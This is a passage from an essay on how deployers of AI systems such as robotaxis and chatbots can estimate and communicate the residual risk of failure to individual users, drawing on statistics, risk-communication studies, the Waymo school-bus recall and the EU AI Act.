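On the actuarial view, the fleet-wide rate is the right estimate for a customer when nobody knows anything more about that customer. This holds for the next ride even if the risks are unequal. A customer who doesn't know which group they belong to has a 99% chance of facing 0.5 failures per 10,000 rides and a 1% chance of facing 50.5, which again averages 1. But the fleet-wide rate overstates the customer's chance of at least one failure over a whole year. The same averaging gives 4.5% rather than 7%, because many of the failures are repeats for the same high-risk customers.

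In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid uses an example to explain when a group's rate applies to one of its members. A teacher who cannot tell a set of students apart should take the failure rate among all of them as the probability that one of them, Karl, will fail. Once the teacher learns that Karl is particularly bright, that rate is no longer the right probability for him, although the rate has not changed.

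Most riders are in the teacher's second position, since they know at least where and when they travel. Suppose a customer is riding to the airport on a rainy night, and the fleet has 0.4 failures per 10,000 airport rides and 3 per 10,000 rides on rainy nights. Both groups include this ride, but their rates differ by a factor of more than seven. Rides to the airport on rainy nights would be a better match, but there is less data on groups that resemble the customer more closely. If the company has only 300 such rides on record, all without a failure, it can show only that their rate is below 1%, or 100 per 10,000.

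This is the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn discussed in 1866. A reference class is the group of cases whose failure rate someone uses to estimate the risk of one case. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects most interpretations of probability, not only those that define probability as frequency.

The problem remains even with better statistics. In medicine, Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that valid methods using different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks. He argues that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members. The 730 robotaxi failures, for example, could come from equal risks or very unequal ones.

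The choice of class also matters when a rider compares a robotaxi with driving. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is relative to average drivers. A sober, attentive driver with half the average crash rate would reduce the risk by 64% by taking a Waymo instead, if Waymo's average rate applied to the same trips.

Dawid uses "deep" risk to mean the value a rate would settle at as more detail is added, and doubts that such a value exists. As the description of a person grows more detailed, fewer people match it, until only that person is left. In the notation used earlier, once the situation x, version v and chance draw z are all fixed, an episode either fails or does not, so its risk is 0 or 1. Any figure in between depends on what the forecaster does not know. Two forecasters with different information can therefore give the same rider different risks without either having made a mistake.

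### Rates that hold within many groups

Dawid also works in the other direction, starting with a forecast for each individual and checking the forecasts against what happens in groups. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is right on average. But on odd-numbered days it rains either every time or never, so the forecasts for those days don't match how often it rains. A good forecaster's probabilities should match the frequency of rain on every subset of days that someone could pick out using the information available beforehand.

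Dawid reports that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such check, their forecasts must eventually converge. But this holds only in the limit of an endless series, so it does not determine the forecast for any particular day or rider. In general, no procedure can guarantee forecasts that pass every check no matter what happens.

Computer scientists have since developed a version that works with limited data. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced, requires forecasts to be accurate within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. For each group S and each forecast value v,

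| (actual rate among members of S whose forecast is v) − v | ≤ α

where α is the permitted error. Telling every robotaxi customer "1 in 10,000" satisfies this for the fleet as a whole. It fails, for a small enough α, as soon as the collection includes the street with the misread junction.

To produce such forecasts, a program looks for a group in which the forecasts are wrong on average, shifts that group's forecasts by the average error, and repeats. If the group contains a share μ of rides and the shift is Δ, the average squared error across all rides falls by μΔ². That error can't go below zero, so the process must stop.

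For rare failures, α has to be very small to be useful. If it is one percentage point, a forecast of no failures for anyone passes, because even the high-risk customers have failures on only about 0.5% of their rides. In the simplest version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' proof, making α ten times smaller multiplies the data needed by a million. They also derive a better bound, and both bounds are worst cases. In practice, 1,000 rides from the bad street would produce about five failures where the fleet-wide rate predicts 0.1. Even if the company checked a million groups of that size, it would have less than an 8% chance of seeing five failures in any of them by luck.

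The company still has to include the right group in its collection. It can't check for a misread junction if its records don't show which junctions each ride passed through.

Multicalibration works in large commercial systems. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a version for web services that significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard way of correcting a model's probabilities, on 24 of 27 models in live tests.

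Two models can both pass the checks on a given collection and still disagree about individuals. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes a procedure that uses such disagreements to improve the models. Suppose one model forecasts 20 failures per 10,000 for a group of 100,000 rides, and the other forecasts 2. If those rides produce 180 failures, the actual rate is 18 per 10,000, so the second model is wrong about this group and the procedure corrects it. The procedure then moves to the next large group on which the models differ. The final two models are at least as accurate as the originals and agree about nearly everyone.

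In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues tested this procedure 4,517 times on forecasts of outcomes such as income and repeat offending. It finished within seven rounds each time, and the disagreement nearly always fell to zero. But two forecasts counted as disagreeing only if they differed by more than 20 percentage points. Forecasts of 2 and 20 failures per 10,000 differ by 0.18 points, so these tests are weak evidence about rare failures.

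Two models with the same limited information can agree on a figure that more detailed records would change, so their agreement doesn't prove the figure correct. Roth and his co-authors do not claim to produce correct individual probabilities. The practical gain for a robotaxi customer is still considerable, because a rate that holds for their street, their usual hours and the weather is much more relevant to them than the fleet's average, even if it is not unique to them.

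### Why nobody can guarantee a rate for every individual

Statisticians have proved that, without making assumptions about the data, no useful method can give every customer a guarantee that holds in their exact circumstances.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference with the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Under 95% *marginal coverage*, the ranges are right for 95% of patients on average. The doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25, provided those patients make up no more than 5% of the total and the ranges are right for everyone else. Under 95% *conditional coverage*, the range has at least a 95% chance of being right for each patient, given everything in that patient's record. A fleet-wide failure rate resembles marginal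 coverage, but the customer is asking for something like conditional coverage.

Marginal coverage is easy to achieve with a method called split conformal prediction. The doctor tests a prediction model on 1,000 patients who weren't in its training data, sorts the errors by size and takes the 951st smallest. Each new patient's range is the model's prediction plus or minus that amount. If the new patient comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 951st. The method works even with a bad model, though the ranges will then be wide.

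Vladimir Vovk in 2012 and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014 proved, as Barber and colleagues recount, that a method which guarantees conditional coverage for every possible population must give ranges of infinite average width for almost every patient. The only exceptions are patients whose descriptions are so coarse that many others share exactly the same one.

When a description includes enough detail, such as exact weight and blood chemistry, no earlier patient matches it exactly. The drug might work quite differently for someone with those values, and the existing data would look the same. A guarantee without assumptions has to cover that possibility, so the range has to include every outcome. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) turns this into a short proof. The proof changes the outcomes at only one input. A sample has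 zero probability of containing that input, so no statistical test can detect the change.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. They proved that essentially no method does better than the crude solution of requiring 99.5% coverage overall. Only 0.5% of patients then get a wrong range, so even if all the errors fall in one group of 10%, that group's error rate is 5%. But this makes the ranges much wider for everyone.

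By the same arithmetic, if the fleet-wide failure rate is r, a group that takes a share δ of all rides cannot have a failure rate above r/δ, or it would have more failures than the whole fleet. With r at 1 in 10,000, a group with 1% of the rides can have at most 1 failure in 100 rides, about twice the rate of the high-risk customers in the example. For one customer among 10,000, δ is also 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 100%, so the average alone doesn't rule out a failure on every ride that customer takes.

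Collecting more rides does not solve this. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) considers intervals meant to contain each person's own probability of an outcome that either happens or doesn't. Even if the intervals need to be right for only 95% of people on average, no amount of data can reduce their average width below a certain minimum. If everyone's true probability is 50%, that minimum is 95 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. Rare failures allow narrower intervals. If every ride carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, Barber's formula gives a minimum width of 10 in 10,000, or 50 in 10,000 if the intervals must be right for 99% of people. The data can't rule out that a few riders face many times the average risk.

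According to *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), the alternatives are to assume something about the data or to accept a guarantee that is only approximate but improves as the data grow. The usual assumption is smoothness, that similar cases have similar outcomes. Even then, describing each case with more features sharply increases the data needed. At a modest degree of smoothness, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data with two features and about 4,000 times as much with ten.

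Smoothness, the assumption that similar cases carry similar risks, is plausible for blood pressure but doubtful for AI systems if their errors are scattered among common inputs, as in the second explanation. A company that estimates one rider's risk from similar rides is assuming that these isolated errors are unimportant.

Guarantees are possible for a limited list of groups. Barber and colleagues adapt split conformal prediction so that the prediction ranges widen for groups where the model makes larger errors. This works well if the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds software for measuring how far a method with good average coverage falls short of conditional coverage.

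### How bad the failures are and who bears them

A missed turn and a broken leg can each count as one failure in a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat the severity of an agent's failures as a separate part of reliability from how consistently it performs. Suppose two services both fail once in 10,000 rides. In one, every failure costs $2,000. In the other, 999 of every 1,000 failures cost nothing and one costs $2 million. An insurer would need to charge 20 cents a ride to cover the average losses of either service, but a customer who could easily absorb a $2,000 loss might never recover from a $2 million one.

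An update can also lower the average risk while raising it for some people. If it halves the risk for the 99% of customers who were already fairly safe and raises it from 50.5 to 60 per 10,000 for the 100 on the bad street, the fleet-wide rate falls by about 15%, but those 100 would have good reason to object. If they were mostly poor or disabled, the company might also be accused of discrimination, the problem that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues designed multicalibration to address.

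A rate per ride divides by the number of passenger trips, but a robotaxi can also injure pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, who never chose to use the service. The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Austin on January 12 was empty, so it endangered only people outside it, including the children boarding the bus.

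## How deployers should describe the remaining risk

A deployer, the company that puts an AI system into service, can describe the remaining risk in five main ways. It can compare the system with people, publish a failure rate, list the conditions in which failures cluster, announce changes and incidents, or indicate the system's confidence in each answer. These help with different decisions, so most users need more than one.

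### A comparison with human drivers

When Waymo announced its school-bus recall in December 2025, its chief safety officer responded to the reports by citing an average. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* quotes him as saying that Waymo's cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". He presumably meant one-twelfth of the human rate, or 92% less.

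An average like this helps a passenger decide whether to take robotaxis at all, and a city decide whether to allow them. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the morning and evening hours when school buses are busiest, and Waymo declined. The average has some bearing on that request too, because pedestrians as a whole might have been in more danger if human drivers had taken over those trips.

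But the average doesn't reveal the defect. The school-bus violations injured nobody, so they added nothing to the count of injury crashes. Even a few injuries might barely have changed the average. Suppose human drivers would have injured 120 pedestrians over the same distance and Waymo's cars injured 10. If the cars had also injured two children beside school buses, the total would be 12, and Waymo could still report ten times fewer injuries.

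The district needed to know how often Waymo's cars passed the stopped buses they met, and how often human drivers do. If the cars met 2,000 stopped buses in Austin that autumn, the 20 violations the district had counted would come to 1%. Before Waymo decided on the recall, its safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the report that NHTSA published gives neither that rate nor Waymo's. The company also said that its repaired cars did better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, and it refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Without the two rates, the district could not check whether that refusal was reasonable.

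Chatbots and office agents are harder to compare with humans, because nobody keeps records of mistakes in office email the way police keep records of crashes.

### A failure rate with its denominator

Deployers can give a failure rate without choosing which people to compare the system with, but the same rate can look very different depending on the denominator. For someone who rides twice a day, one failure in 10,000 rides means about a 7% chance of a failure within a year, if every ride carries the same risk. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends a format such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", which includes the group and time interval that "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" leaves out.

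The format also affects how large a risk seems. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, showed 700 people in the UK five risks of dying from the disease, from 0.1% to 20%. Among participants who saw only the numbers, those who read a frequency such as "10 in 1,000" rated the risk higher than those who read "1%". Freeman and colleagues recommend mainly using percentages, with the expected number in 10,000 added for balance. A company that gave only the percentage would make its product look slightly safer.

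Details about the person affected ratings much more than the format did. When the researchers mismatched people and risks, participants rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with a heart condition and diabetes higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man. They evidently gave more weight to the description than to the number. A robotaxi passenger may likewise give more weight to the dry, familiar street than to a published failure rate.

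People can also make poor use of a rate they have read and understood. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants working alone got 37.0% of the answers right. After they saw an AI system's answers and learned that it had been right about 76% of the time in the past, their accuracy rose to only 49.8%. They would have scored much higher by copying all its answers if the AI did about as well as usual. When they also saw its explanations, they became more confident but no more accurate.

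### Whether to state the uncertainty

A company may worry that people will distrust its failure rate if it admits that the rate is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that whether people lose trust in a number depends mostly on how its uncertainty is expressed. The evidence comes from four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

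In one of four online experiments, 1,122 people read a short text containing an official figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that the figure was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Readers who saw only the figure gave it an average trust rating of 4.52 on a seven-point scale. The range lowered this to 4.31, a difference that could easily be chance, while the vague statement lowered it to 3.51. Across the four experiments, a range had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries. A second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, extended the result to forecasts, which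 matters here because passengers use a past failure rate to predict their next rides.

These results support publishing a range, but they don't show that readers will understand it. Van der Bles and colleagues found that a range four times as wide did not make people see the figure as significantly more uncertain. Readers might therefore not notice when a company's range is so wide that the estimate is almost useless. The word "estimated" alone conveyed no uncertainty. The numbers in the study came from official statisticians, and people may react differently to a company that describes its own product.

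### Conditions in which failures cluster

A list of conditions in which a model performs poorly is useful when the user can recognize those conditions and act on them. The chest X-ray model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined was much worse at detecting a collapsed lung in patients without a chest drain. A hospital that knew this could send those images to a radiologist first, since anyone can see whether there is a drain. Halimi and colleagues found groups of X-rays that differed in how much of the signal lay in fine detail. A warning about those groups would not help a radiologist who could not tell which images belonged to them.

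If the deployer can recognize a condition in which its system performs poorly, it should usually exclude that condition rather than warn about it, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. The users' list then covers only conditions that the software cannot detect reliably, or that the deployer accepts because the service is still worth having.

The main objection to listing the conditions in which a system fails is that the list will be incomplete. It can't include rare situations that nobody has encountered yet, and errors scattered among common inputs have no shared condition to list. Readers may also assume that any condition not on the list is safe. The deployer can partly correct this by also giving the failure rate outside the listed conditions.

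### Notices of changes and incidents

A failure rate describes the software that was running when the company measured it, so customers need to know when that software changes. A business that uses a language model to sort insurance claims could then repeat its own tests before relying on the new version. However, most changes are harmless, and the company often doesn't know which ones matter. In August 2025, for example, Waymo could have announced its change to how its cars predicted other road users' intentions, but parents would probably not have connected the change with how the cars behaved around school buses.

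Incident notices have to balance speed against detail. Customers who read OpenAI's notice about its 6.1 Sol model could avoid the affected parts of the API and postpone non-urgent work. But they could not tell from it whether the model's answers were wrong or only slow, or how many customers the problem affected. A company can publish a notice like this within minutes, but it should add those facts once it has them.

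The same page has a good example of a stated limit. OpenAI explains that its availability figures are aggregates across all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that an individual customer's availability may vary with the tier, model and features in use. For example, if one model receives 1% of all requests and fails to respond to 10% of them, while everything else works perfectly, overall availability is still 99.9%, but customers of that model have 90%. OpenAI names the factors customers can ask about but gives no figures for them. The caveat also covers only uptime, which is not lowered by a wrong answer that arrives promptly.

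### A confidence signal in each episode

A failure rate describes many episodes, whereas a confidence signal is meant to indicate whether a particular answer is likely to be wrong. Interpreting such a signal is like interpreting a medical test, which doctors often find difficult.

*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) recounts an experiment in which Ulrich Hoffrage and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians about a screening test for colon cancer. The cancer affects 0.3% of people, and the test detects 50% of cases but also gives a positive result for 3% of people without cancer. The physicians estimated how likely a patient with a positive result was to have cancer. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and only one came close to the right answer, about 5%.

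Another 24 physicians received the same information as natural frequencies, meaning counts from a single group of people. Out of 10,000 people, 30 have cancer, and 15 of these test positive. Of the 9,970 without cancer, about 300 also test positive. So 15 of the roughly 315 people who test positive have cancer. Sixteen of the 24 physicians got this right.

Training helps too. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynecologists solved a similar problem when they had only percentages, and 87% did so after learning to convert them into natural frequencies. But *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a review of many such studies in which an average of only 24% of people succeeded with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. In the paper's own study, many of those who failed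 had converted the counts back into probabilities.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 answers from a chatbot are wrong, and that it flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It then flags 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so only 16 of the 114 flagged answers (14%) are wrong, as are 4 of the 886 without a flag. Many people given only the 80% and 10% figures would conclude that a flagged answer is probably wrong, so a company should publish these counts alongside the flag. The experiments do not show that "1 ride in 10,000" is clearer than "0.01%", because, as Hoffrage and colleagues point out, an isolated ratio is not a natural frequency.

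The signal also has to distinguish successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure this separately from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual success. An agent that reports 90% confidence in every task and succeeds in 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help deployers decide which tasks to check. Rabanser and colleagues think agents' ability to predict their own failures urgently needs research.

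Even a fairly good confidence signal can mislead users. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some users took a confidence score to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it showed how far the sources agreed, or that the AI had already checked its answer. Trust fell much more when a wrong answer had a high score than when a right answer had a low one. The study therefore suggests that scores should err on the low side, but too much caution also has drawbacks. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging led people to accept fewer answers but did not make people more accurate. In another experiment, people sensibly relied less on low-confidence recommendations, but their decisions did not improve because they also found those cases hard. Confidence signals are most useful to people who have another way to get the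 answer.

### How warnings wear off

After months without a failure, people pay less attention to warnings and watch the system less closely. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for drawing diagrams that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Those who saw more errors used it less. But even the lowest of these rates is a thousand times higher than one failure in 10,000, and most users of a system that reliable will see no failures for a long time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of errors. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people catch more of a system's failures when it fails more often, but even then they do worse than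 when they do the task by hand.

Researchers have measured this in cars with partial automation, which steer and control their speed but require the driver to keep watching the road. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) followed ten Volvo drivers for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The follow-up, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), covered 29 Volvo drivers in three groups. Two groups became more distracted over the month. The third did not, but its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

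The follow-up also covered 14 people who drove a Tesla that reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel. They received 3,858 reminders in about 12,000 miles, or one every three miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, but the number that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%, because the drivers had learned to silence the reminder quickly. They also looked away from the road more than before around the time of each reminder.

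People who supervise software agents less closely are not always complacent. In an Anthropic study of Claude Code, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving every step to intervening when something looked wrong.

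General disclaimers on chatbots have a similar problem. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey in which most people already knew that AI makes mistakes and gave low marks to phrases like "AI can make mistakes". They preferred specific advice, such as to verify the results, though they may not follow the advice they prefer. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short texts with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or not at all. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much influence people said it had. But this measure is weak, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who saw one at the top (3.26). Some participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the text more.

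Deployers should therefore save warnings for times when the risk is higher and the user can do something about it. They should also not assume that users will catch rare failures.

### What the rules require

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a full description of the risk, for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system's provider, usually its developer, to give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The instructions must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must include planned changes, necessary software updates and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for specific groups of people.

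These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. One reason was that the technical standards companies can follow to comply were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Article 13 does not require a range around the accuracy figure or the period it covers. It also does not require a deployer that receives the information, such as a hospital, to pass it on to patients. Cars fall mainly under separate EU vehicle rules, so the article would not apply directly to a robotaxi.

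For medical devices, the international risk-management standard ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to inform users of significant residual risks in the documents that accompany the device. It does not require them to state a failure rate or use a particular format. The maker of the chest X-ray model would have good reason to mention its weakness on patients without drains, but could do so without giving any figures.

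In the United States, a vehicle manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, which publishes the report, and must normally notify the owners. Waymo owned every car in the school-bus recall and had already repaired them all, so it concluded in its report that no owner needed a notice. That follows from a rule written for people who buy cars, but it leaves out passengers and the children at the bus stop. Waymo filed the report on December 10, 2025, 23 days after it had repaired the last car. In October, a parent could have learned of the danger only from the news or the school.

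The report describes the defect and its cause well but omits the number of stopped buses the cars met, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

### A model notice

A robotaxi company could combine most of these elements in a short notice. All the figures in this one are invented:

> From April 1 to September 30, 2026, about 10 in every 100,000 rides failed, meaning the car hit something, entered a closed road or could not finish the trip (200 of 2 million rides; likely range 7 to 13 per 100,000). This is an average, so your own risk may be higher or lower. Six failures injured someone, none seriously. In heavy rain after dark or near temporary lane closures, about 100 in every 100,000 rides failed, compared with about 5 elsewhere. We may not know every condition in which failures are more common. These figures cover software releases 13.8 to 14.2, and all cars have run 14.2 since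 September 3. If rain or roadworks affect your trip, you may want to postpone it. If the car enters a closed road, you can press Help to reach a person.

The notice defines "failure" because a company could otherwise lower its rate by counting only crashes. It gives the counts so that readers can check the rate, and it uses 100,000 rides as the denominator throughout. A review of health communication, *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, found that a common denominator makes risks easier to compare.

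The company has assumed that failures come in groups of about four, which widens the range. If all 200 had been independent, the range would be only 9 to 11 per 100,000. The dates show that the record doesn't include a winter.

The sentence about personal risk is there because some passengers face much more risk than others. Freeman and colleagues admit they were wrong to label a figure for people with similar characteristics "your risk" in their test materials.

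Deployers should report severity separately because most failed rides cause only a delay. Six injuries in 2 million rides is a rate of 0.3 per 100,000. None of the injuries was serious, but by the rule of three the true rate of serious injury could still be as high as 0.15 per 100,000 rides.

The weak conditions cover 5% of the rides but half of the failures. A passenger who avoids them faces about half the average risk.

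The release numbers let readers see how much of the record applies to the cars now on the road. The whole fleet ran release 14.2 for only the last four weeks of the period, or about 300,000 rides. The company could have detected a large increase in failures over that many rides, but not a small one.

A self-driving taxi company should publish its full notice about the remaining risk where people who never ride in its cars can also read it. In the app, it should repeat the warning about rain and roadworks only when either affects the planned trip, so that passengers don't learn to dismiss it.
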